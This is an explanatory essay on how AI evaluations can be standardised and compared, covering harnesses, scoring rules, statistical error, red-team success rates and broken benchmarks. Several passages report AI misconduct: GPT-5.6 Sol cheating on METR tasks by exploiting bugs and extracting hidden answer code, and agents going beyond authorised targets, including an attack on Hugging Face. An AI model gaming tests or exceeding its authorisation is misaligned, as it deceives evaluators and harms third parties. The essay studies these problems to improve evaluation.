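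Written reasons are not enough, because a persuasive explanation can accompany a poor test. The reviewers must also be independent of the developer, with access to the model and enough time before release to repeat some of the tests or try their own. Somebody must have the power to delay the release if the answers are unsatisfactory. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Outside reviewers can evidently question a method without rejecting its conclusion. But METR has no legal power to hold back a model if it rejects the conclusion too.

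Regulators should also publish which explanations they accept and which they reject, as far as security allows. Other developers could then see what counts as adequate, and repeated decisions could develop into the more specific rules that Schuett and colleagues expect. If regulators decide in private, each developer may negotiate its own standard.

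## The case for fixing the grading and leaving the rest open

A mixed standard could fix the grading in advance and leave the elicitation to the evaluator, since there are strong arguments for both choices.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took roughly this position in *Best Practice*, which it completed in July 2026. Rubrics and graders have to be the same for every model, while prompts and settings depend on the purpose. Evaluators also choose which existing tests to run, and the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it sets no thresholds. Two evaluators who choose different tests can both follow the guidance and have no scores to compare.

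### Why prompts can vary when graders can't

Suppose a team tests two models on the same programming tasks, with the same grader throughout and enough tasks that chance hardly affects the results. The figures are invented and show the percentage of tasks solved.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48 | 61 |
| Prompt tuned for A | 70 | 55 |
| Prompt tuned for B | 52 | 64 |

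With the plain prompt, B leads by 13 points. When each model gets its best prompt, A leads 70 to 64. Both rankings are correct, but for different uses. A company that has built the plain prompt into its product and can't change it should choose B. A safety team that wants to know how much help an attacker could get should use the best-prompt scores, because attackers can rewrite their prompts too. If that team used only the plain prompt, it would underestimate A by 22 points and wrongly conclude that B was more capable.

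There is no similar reason to use a different grader for each model. A better prompt can improve the model's answers for anyone who uses it, but a more lenient grader raises only the score. If a stricter grader had taken 8 points off A's best result, B would have led 64 to 62 even though neither model's answers had changed.

A shared grader can still be unfair. For example, an AI grader that gives longer answers higher scores will favour the wordier model. The Network therefore asks evaluators to check their graders for bias and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

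Evaluators may find that their rubric doesn't work. The Network lets them refine it after seeing some early outputs. Grading stays consistent, as the Network requires, if they then rescore everything they graded under the old rubric. If a team grades A's answers, then decides that partly correct answers deserve half marks, and applies the new rule only to B, it has graded A and B by different standards.

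The case for a single grader is weaker for AI agents. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that two agents can reach the same final state with very different risks and costs. A grader that checks only the final state would give them the same score. Xuan and colleagues want evaluators to standardise how they specify and report their claims, but to keep a variety of test environments and judging methods. They worry that if the field settles on a few protocols too early, it will define competence too narrowly, and that systems may adapt to a particular judge. They therefore recommend checking whether a conclusion holds under alternative judges.

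This goes further than the Network's position because it also leaves some of the grading open. The two don't directly contradict each other, since the Network's guidance excludes agents. Its members plan to work on guidance for agents next.

### The US draft guidance

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

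The second part deals with the evaluation protocol, which is the full procedure for selecting test items, prompting the model and scoring its outputs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists four of the draft's principles for designing one:

- comparability
- external validity, which means that test conditions should resemble real use
- cost control
- performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation

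Evaluators should then document the protocol's settings, track their results and look for bugs. In their reports, they should share details of the evaluation, consider giving results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The four principles can conflict. A realistic test might give each model the tools its customers use, which makes the models harder to compare. Running every task ten times reduces chance error but costs about ten times as much. Following the guidance still takes a lot of judgement, although the guidance makes that judgement easier for others to examine.

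The Princeton researchers think the draft is too open about the number of runs per task. It lets evaluators adjust that number to balance cost against uncertainty, while the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Suppose two agents each solve 70% of tasks. One always fails the same tasks, so its user can give those tasks to a person. The other fails different tasks each time, so its user never knows which results to check. A single run would give both agents about the same score. In their study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

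NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. The Network's July document still links to the January draft. On 24 November, NIST opened comments on another initial draft, this one about uplift, the extra help a model gives its users (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2 has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

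Other NIST projects fix much more or much less. In July, NIST (2026) launched a testing programme in which it supplies common data, metrics and scoring, and tests volunteers' models on data that developers haven't seen. By contrast, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. Two organisations could follow all four stages and produce assessments with no tasks or metrics in common.

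### Fixing the procedure before, during and after a test

A standard can also require evaluators to keep certain records without specifying which test to run. Three kinds of record cover different stages of an evaluation and expose different errors.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol in which evaluators pre-register their goals, design and plan before the test begins. They can change the plan later, but they must document and justify each change. Readers can then compare the published report with the original plan.

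Registering a plan mainly exposes selective reporting. Suppose a developer registers three benchmarks and says it will average over three attempts at each task, but then reports only two benchmarks and counts the best attempt. Readers will notice both changes. Without the registered plan, they might never learn of the third benchmark. Carro and colleagues complain that the largest developers say very little in their model reports about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. They also argue that documents written only after a test can make questionable practices look respectable.

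Pre-registration can't rule out that a developer has already run the tests in private. The Network describes a stricter procedure in which evaluators review and approve the experiments, and draft the report, before they set up the model for testing. Outside evaluators can do this for an unreleased model, but a developer has had access to its own model throughout training.

During the test, evaluators can keep the log of changes that the Network asks for, including settings that they tried and discarded. For the two models in the earlier example, it might look like this:

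| Model | Prompt | Reason for change | Score on tuning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain prompt | – | 50 |
| A | Asks for a plan first | Model skipped steps | 59 |
| A | Asks for shorter answers | Answers broke off | 67 |
| A | Adds a worked example | Wrong output format | 72 |
| B | Plain prompt | – | 60 |
| B | Shortens the instructions | Model repeated them | 66 |

The log shows how many attempts went into each prompt and whether the team treated the models alike. If the team also labels each run as debugging, tuning or final, it can't easily present a lucky early run as the result.

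The final scores of 70 and 64 came from tasks that the team had not used for tuning. The Network considers failing to separate tuning tasks from final evaluation tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests starting with two to five tasks for exploration, then using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, that could mean 4, 150 and 46 tasks.

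Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts directly on the 46 final tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each. If luck varies independently between prompts, the best of the 20 will score about 64% on average, and the evaluator would report 14 points of luck as capability. Choosing the prompt on other tasks removes this bias, but with only 46 final tasks, a score near 50% is still typically off by about 7 points by chance, so a lead as small as A's could easily be luck. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

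After the test, evaluators can record the result in a shared format. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, developed such a format and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each record describes one run in five blocks:

- who produced the result, and whether it came from a test run, a paper or a leaderboard
- which model they tested, and through which provider or software
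- the settings, such as the temperature and the number of samples
- the scores, including the type of metric and whether a higher or lower number is better
- optionally, the individual prompts, outputs and scores

The project also takes results from old logs and papers, so people can fill in a record long after the run. The format shows where tests with the same name followed different procedures. For example, two evaluators reported 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model on the same benchmark because they used different harnesses. The database keeps both results and shows the difference in harness in their records.

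A shared format doesn't reveal results that nobody submitted, so it can't replace pre-registration. The automatic checks on new records look for missing fields, missing files and possible duplicates, but they can't establish that an evaluator used the recorded settings.

### Comparing models or comparing effort

Critics of tailored elicitation can object that it compares the effort spent on each model rather than the models themselves. A model's "best prompt" is only the best one that somebody has found. In the log, the team made three changes for A and only one for B. If two more changes had raised B's final score to 73, B would have led.

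Uneven effort can be unintentional, for instance if the team has worked with A for longer, but it can also be deliberate. A developer has a reason to tune its own model more carefully if it wants to beat a rival's, and to stop tuning early if it wants the model to stay below a danger threshold.

One reply is to fix the effort instead of the prompt, by giving each model the same number of changes, staff time and computing budget. Evaluators could also use a program to search for prompts, since the Network accepts prompt optimisation by a language model as well as by hand. This would make the comparison fairer, but not exact. Staff can achieve more in ten hours with a model they know, and an automated optimiser may write prompts that suit some models better than others.

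The log can also show where too little work was done. A's three changes gained 9, 8 and 5 points, so further work would probably have added less. B gained 6 points from the only change anyone tried. Readers should therefore treat B's 64 as a minimum.

Evaluators can also report results from a shared prompt alongside those from tuned prompts. In the example, they would publish 48 and 61 for the shared plain prompt and 70 and 64 for the tuned ones. A buyer would see from A's 22-point gap that the model depends heavily on how people phrase their requests. This is a realistic concern, because the Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with technical faults but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

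The objection is strongest against rankings. An evaluator who publishes one should probably use a shared prompt or a fixed amount of effort, and say which. For a safety threshold, the evaluator doesn't need to put equal effort into the two models, but does need to put enough into each to match what a serious attacker could do. If the threshold is 68, the evaluator can't declare B safe at 64 after trying only one change to its prompt.

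### When records show only that two results differ

Detailed records may show that one laboratory allowed a single attempt per task and another allowed ten, and still leave readers with two scores they can't compare. The database that Batzner and colleagues built prevents some false comparisons, but it can't replace a shared procedure.

Sometimes, though, a detailed record is enough to calculate a comparable figure. Suppose the first laboratory reports that its model solved 30% of tasks in one attempt each, and the second reports that its model solved 62% of the same tasks at least once in ten attempts. If the second laboratory stored the result of every attempt, anyone can average them and might find a success rate of 28% per attempt. That figure is comparable with the first laboratory's 30% if the procedures were otherwise the same.

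A ten-attempt score can't be calculated from one attempt per task. If the first model always solves the same 30% of tasks, it will still score 30% with ten attempts. If it has a 30% chance on every task, it will score about 97%, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. One attempt per task can't show which case is closer to the truth.

Stored outputs also let a third party rescore both models' answers with one grader. Rescoring can't correct for different prompts, because an answer to one prompt doesn't show how the model would have answered another. This somewhat weakens the case for fixing the grading first, since grading is the easiest part to repair afterwards. However, rescoring is possible only if the evaluators kept the outputs and will share them, and the decision to release a model may be made before anyone has rescored the results.

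Such records are often incomplete. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter format would exclude many existing results, and they make individual outputs optional. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members agreed that report templates are useful, but attendees at their discussions reached no consensus on how flexible the templates should be.

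Evaluators also have good reasons to withhold some material. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators be as transparent as possible but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons or cyberattacks. For these tests, only people with confidential access could rescore the answers.

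## Whether naming a test makes results comparable

Readers see most benchmark scores as the name of a test and a percentage. The name isn't enough to make scores comparable, because two people who run the same test on the same model can get scores more than 30 points apart. The cause of the gap depends on which details of the test the name leaves unspecified.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games in which an AI model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the test. On one day in September 2026, it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same unpublished tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

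The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can reuse its work. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings ("max" for the first, "high" for the second), so it's better to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

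| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The reasoning setting affects scores a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter, so adding a fixed number of points to one column would not produce the other.

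ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like comparison because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The adapter figure shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both figures and labels them.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard approach in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the public tasks, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with that harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed both settings. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products. It benefits from that advice, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that the settings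 have a large effect.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize uses a generic harness because it wants the benchmark to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good argument against harnesses written for particular games, but a weaker one against retained reasoning, which gives the model no outside information about the game.

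A shared harness can also favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than it hurts models trained differently. In results from CORE-Bench Hard, a test for AI agents, Batzner and colleagues found that switching harnesses substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude Opus model and lowered that of another. The Standard scores can therefore show which model does better with the Standard harness, but not which would do better with a different one.

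Labelling a score with its harness helps only if people repeat the label. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92.1 points to 54.9. That is still a very large improvement, but about 37 points of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

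The same problem affected much simpler tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In 2023, people found that Meta's model LLaMA 65B had two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, the pair that Batzner and colleagues traced to different harnesses. A program can score a multiple-choice question by having the model answer with a letter, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the full text of each answer. A model that does well under one method may do badly under another, for instance because it writes a sentence instead of the letter the program checks for.

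### The scoring rule

METR's time horizon is one of the most quoted measures of what AI agents can do. To calculate it, METR first pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

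p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated such attempts:

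| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model, the tasks and the runs are the same. Each rule for scoring cheating has some justification. A model that cheated didn't solve the task, but it might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with software skills that it didn't show. Leaving the attempt out avoids both errors but loses data.

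METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement because the result depends too heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The largest figures are also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers measurements with its current task suite unreliable.

METR had a scoring rule before it tested Sol, and the rule gave a definite horizon of 11.3 hours. But evaluators have to find the cheating before they can apply the rule. METR flags suspicious runs by keyword search, with language models and by hand, and several people then review them. A second evaluator who followed the same written rule but missed half the cheating would count the missed cases as successes and report a longer horizon. METR also suspects that the prompts and exact task wording affect how often models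 cheat, so two evaluators using different prompts could get different results even if both caught every case.

Despite the uncertainty, METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge the risk. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This approach is reasonable for a model clearly below a threshold, but would be much less convincing for one close to it.

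Smaller differences in time horizon can be hard to interpret even without cheating. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its error bars had usually been about a factor of two in each direction and were getting wider. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR still thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

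The choice of curve also matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The full title of METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

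A test's name also doesn't specify how much credit to give for unfinished or inefficient work. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 ten-step tasks. The first completes nine steps of every task, while the second finishes 50 tasks and completes no steps of the rest. If the evaluator gives credit for each completed step, the first agent scores 90% and the second 50%. If only finished tasks count, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%. An employer who can have a person do the last step might prefer the first agent, while one who wants the agent to work without help would prefer the second.

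ARC-AGI-3 shows that a scoring rule can also greatly change human scores. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of its games. But the benchmark compares the number of moves with a human baseline, so solutions that take many moves score lower. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who read "humans solve 100%" next to a model's score of 50% might conclude that the model plays far worse than a typical person, even though it scored slightly higher than the average tester.

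Sometimes evaluators use one word for two formulas. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Evaluators add up the model's prediction errors, divide by the length of the text, and take the exponential. Some count the length in words and others in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. Batzner and colleagues give both versions for two older models:

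| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's by the first formula and 1.4 times Llama's by the second. The ratios differ because the two models split the text differently. Using the same per-token formula for both models would therefore still not put their scores on the same scale.

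### Access, search and software

Evaluators usually reach a model through a programming interface (API), while most people use a chat window. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* tested whether this matters for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. The researchers took 401 prompts from two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on safety. They sent each prompt through both the API and the public chat page, with and without web search, three times per combination. This gave 4,812 responses, which they collected within a week to limit the effect of changes to the service.

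Without search, the chat page was about 2 to 3 points less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one benchmark, reversed which route did better. In some conditions, up to 21% of prompts got different answers across the three runs. These differences don't matter much for ranking models that are 20 points apart, but they matter more if a regulator wants to know whether the product meets an 80% pass mark and the evaluator has tested only the API, which scored 82%.

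The researchers excluded refusals from the accuracy score and reported them separately. Without the separate figure, the score could mislead readers. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly scores 80%. If it refuses ten of the questions it would have got wrong, its score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%.

Rerunning the same software on the same model doesn't guarantee the same result either. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared their scores with the official ones question by question. They found several kinds of mismatch:

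- On one benchmark, the two runs used entirely different examples, because other software in the pipeline had changed the order of the rows.
- On another, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, which scored zero. The local run produced real answers with low scores.
- On a third, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is what the researchers would expect from randomness in the model's answers.

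Some smaller disagreements remained after Batzner and colleagues had accounted for these. The first two problems are ordinary bugs that a more detailed standard might not have prevented. The researchers found them because they had a score for every question. With only the averages, they might have attributed the differences to chance.

Most published results don't include enough information for this kind of investigation. In Batzner and colleagues' database, 98% of entries don't identify the platform that ran the model. Only 23% give the temperature setting, averaged across reporting formats.

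### Success rates from red teaming

Attack success rates are harder to compare than benchmark scores because attackers also make choices about targets, access and persistence. Ulurmak and Kurban decided not to calculate an overall success rate in their survey. They avoided comparing figures across papers when differences in protocol changed what the figures measured. They also didn't treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the paper was unclear about the number of attempts or the judge. Their caution was justified, but it means that a large literature can't be used to rank models by how easy they are to attack.

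The way testers select prompts can make comparisons misleading even if the attempts and the judge are the same. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 harmful prompts on an old model, which has a 50% chance of answering each one. The team keeps the roughly 500 prompts that worked and uses them to test a new model that is exactly as weak. The new model will answer about half of them, so the failure rate will appear to have fallen from 100% to 50% although nothing has improved. The team can avoid this by running the selected prompts again on the old model, which would also answer about half.

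After its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI recently reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better on the test if it also ran without those safeguards and both models had the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. If Astra had the safeguards, the 0% would be a result for the model and safeguards together. Either way, a different set of tasks could give different rates.

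Red-team results can be comparable if the red team tests every model on the same sample of target behaviours under the same conditions. The team can still adapt its wording to each model, as real attackers would. But if it spends an hour on one model and a week on another, it can't use the two success rates to compare the models.

### How much of a difference is chance

Even when the procedure is identical, a score can vary because the model answers inconsistently or because the test happens to contain questions that suit it. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review that found only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

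*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, sets out a way to separate these sources of variation. It uses results from 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test could have contained.

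The distinction changes the margin of error. Let B be the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. Let W be the variance within questions, meaning how inconsistently it answers the same question. With n questions and r runs of each, the squared standard error is

- W / (n × r) for benchmark accuracy
- B / n + W / (n × r) for generalized accuracy

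More runs reduce only the part that contains W. To reduce the part that contains B, the evaluator needs more questions.

METR's results for GPT-5 give a feeling for the sizes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. If its chance on the mixed tasks was 50%, then B is about 0.167 and W about 0.083. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

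| Design | Error for these tasks | Error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 100 tasks, six runs each | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 600 tasks, one run each | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The last two designs both need 600 runs. Repeating the same 100 tasks measures performance on those tasks precisely, but is much less informative about the wider skill. Repetition is still useful for other reasons, such as checking whether the model is reliable.

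NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So an evaluator can correctly report that one model did better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, without showing that it's better at difficult science questions in general. If a standard names a benchmark but not the kind of accuracy, readers could interpret a result either way.

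Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show how an average score can hide a difference in behaviour. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a task with small tables of data and a task on whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but the table questions varied more in difficulty, with some much harder than others.

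Keller and colleagues estimate these quantities with generalized linear mixed models. Roughly, such a model assigns each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. NIST found that this often gives narrower margins of error than simple averaging but requires more assumptions about the data. It also found that the difficulty labels assigned by the GPQA-Diamond question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who uses such labels to balance two versions of a test could therefore end up with one version harder than the other.

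ARC Prize's procedure leaves some of this uncertainty unmeasured. Its testing policy is to use a single run, without averaging. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning, though most people would expect the reverse. With one run of each, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but ARC Prize reported costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for the Astra results. It may have waived the cap or counted the costs differently. The cap matters for comparisons because a model that has to stop at the limit will probably score lower than one that can continue.

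### What to fix, and how to find out if it is enough

The evidence doesn't support a single list of settings that every evaluator should fix. It depends on what the evaluator wants to compare:

| Comparison | Keep the same | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models inside one existing product | Tasks, prompts, harness, settings, attempts, scoring | Only the model |
| The most that each model can do | Tasks, scoring, limits on cost and effort | Prompts, harness |
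| Products as customers get them | Tasks, scoring, testing period | Everything that the developer supplies |
| Resistance to attack | Sample of harms, access, attempts, judge | Wording of each attack |
| A model and a threshold | Tasks and scoring used to set the threshold, including the treatment of cheating | Prompts and harness, if the threshold assumes best performance |

Scoring appears in every row except the fourth, which lists the judge instead. The harness appears in only one row. This is consistent with the view that evaluators can tailor elicitation more safely than grading. But the METR case suggests that a standard for agents has to specify how evaluators will look for cheating as well as how they will count it.

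It is unclear how much two competent teams' results would still differ if both teams fixed everything in the relevant row. The HELM reruns are the closest evidence, and they suggest that most of the disagreement on short-answer questions can be traced and explained. The same may not be true for agents that work for hours with many tools.

A suitable experiment could use six evaluation teams, five models and 300 agent tasks, divided into three sets of 100. Each team would test all the models under three conditions:

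1. The team gets only the tasks and the name of the test.
2. It also gets the harness, the settings and the number of attempts.
3. It also gets the scoring rule, the procedure for finding cheating and an identical copy of the software environment.

The organisers would rotate the sets of tasks between teams, so that each condition covers all 300 tasks and no team sees a task twice. Five runs per task makes 45,000 runs in total, which the teams should complete within a few weeks to limit how much the hosted models change during the study. All six teams would also score one common batch of stored runs. If their scores agree on that batch but differ on their own runs, the difference comes from how they ran the models.

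A single run of ARC-AGI-3 for each of 30 combinations of team and model would cost about $780,000, based on the $26,098 that ARC Prize reported for Astra's best Standard result. A first attempt could use cheaper tasks, as long as they require agents to take many steps.

The analysis should separate differences between teams that shift every model's score equally, which leave each team's ranking intact, from differences that favour particular models. If the model-specific effects were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between two models would vary between teams with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Roughly one team in eight would then reverse a true lead of 5 points, even with unlimited runs.

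If disagreement under the third condition were no larger than expected by chance, a regulator could accept results from different teams and compare them directly. If teams still favoured different models, a longer specification might not help much, and the regulator would do better to have one team test all the models it wants to rank.

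## How long a named test keeps its meaning

A policy that names a test and a pass mark relies on a given score meaning the same next year as it does today. That meaning can change even if nobody edits the test. The best models may all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. Test questions may have appeared in a model's training data, known as contamination, so that a high score partly reflects memory. The test may also contain unnoticed errors.

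Errors in a test matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of a test's tasks have a wrong answer key. A model that can solve 20% of the sound tasks loses about 2 points to these errors, while a model that can solve all of them loses 10. Every failure recorded for the second model comes from an error in the test.

### Two coding benchmarks

The programming test SWE-bench gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the request was dealt with. The model changes the code, and passes if the new code passes hidden tests that check both the change itself and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500 that seemed sound. Developers then widely reported scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, when they released models.

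OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting those scores in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know if the remaining failures were the models' or the benchmark's. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

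- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 problems, all of them hard for a strong model. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. If those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model was already at 81%.

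Models already knew some of the problems and their fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled a parameter that the project had introduced in a later release. A model could therefore pass the 84% mark without getting better at programming.

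OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added. It says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but we can't work out the size of the effect from the models' ability to recite some of the problems.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents examined these more closely, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

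If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is partly because some tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers thought this was the most common fault, but the agents found it less than half as often. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Some errors raise scores and others lower them, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct an old score.

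### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps mostly private. Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a program can check the answers. The hardest group, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a second version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, which left 43.

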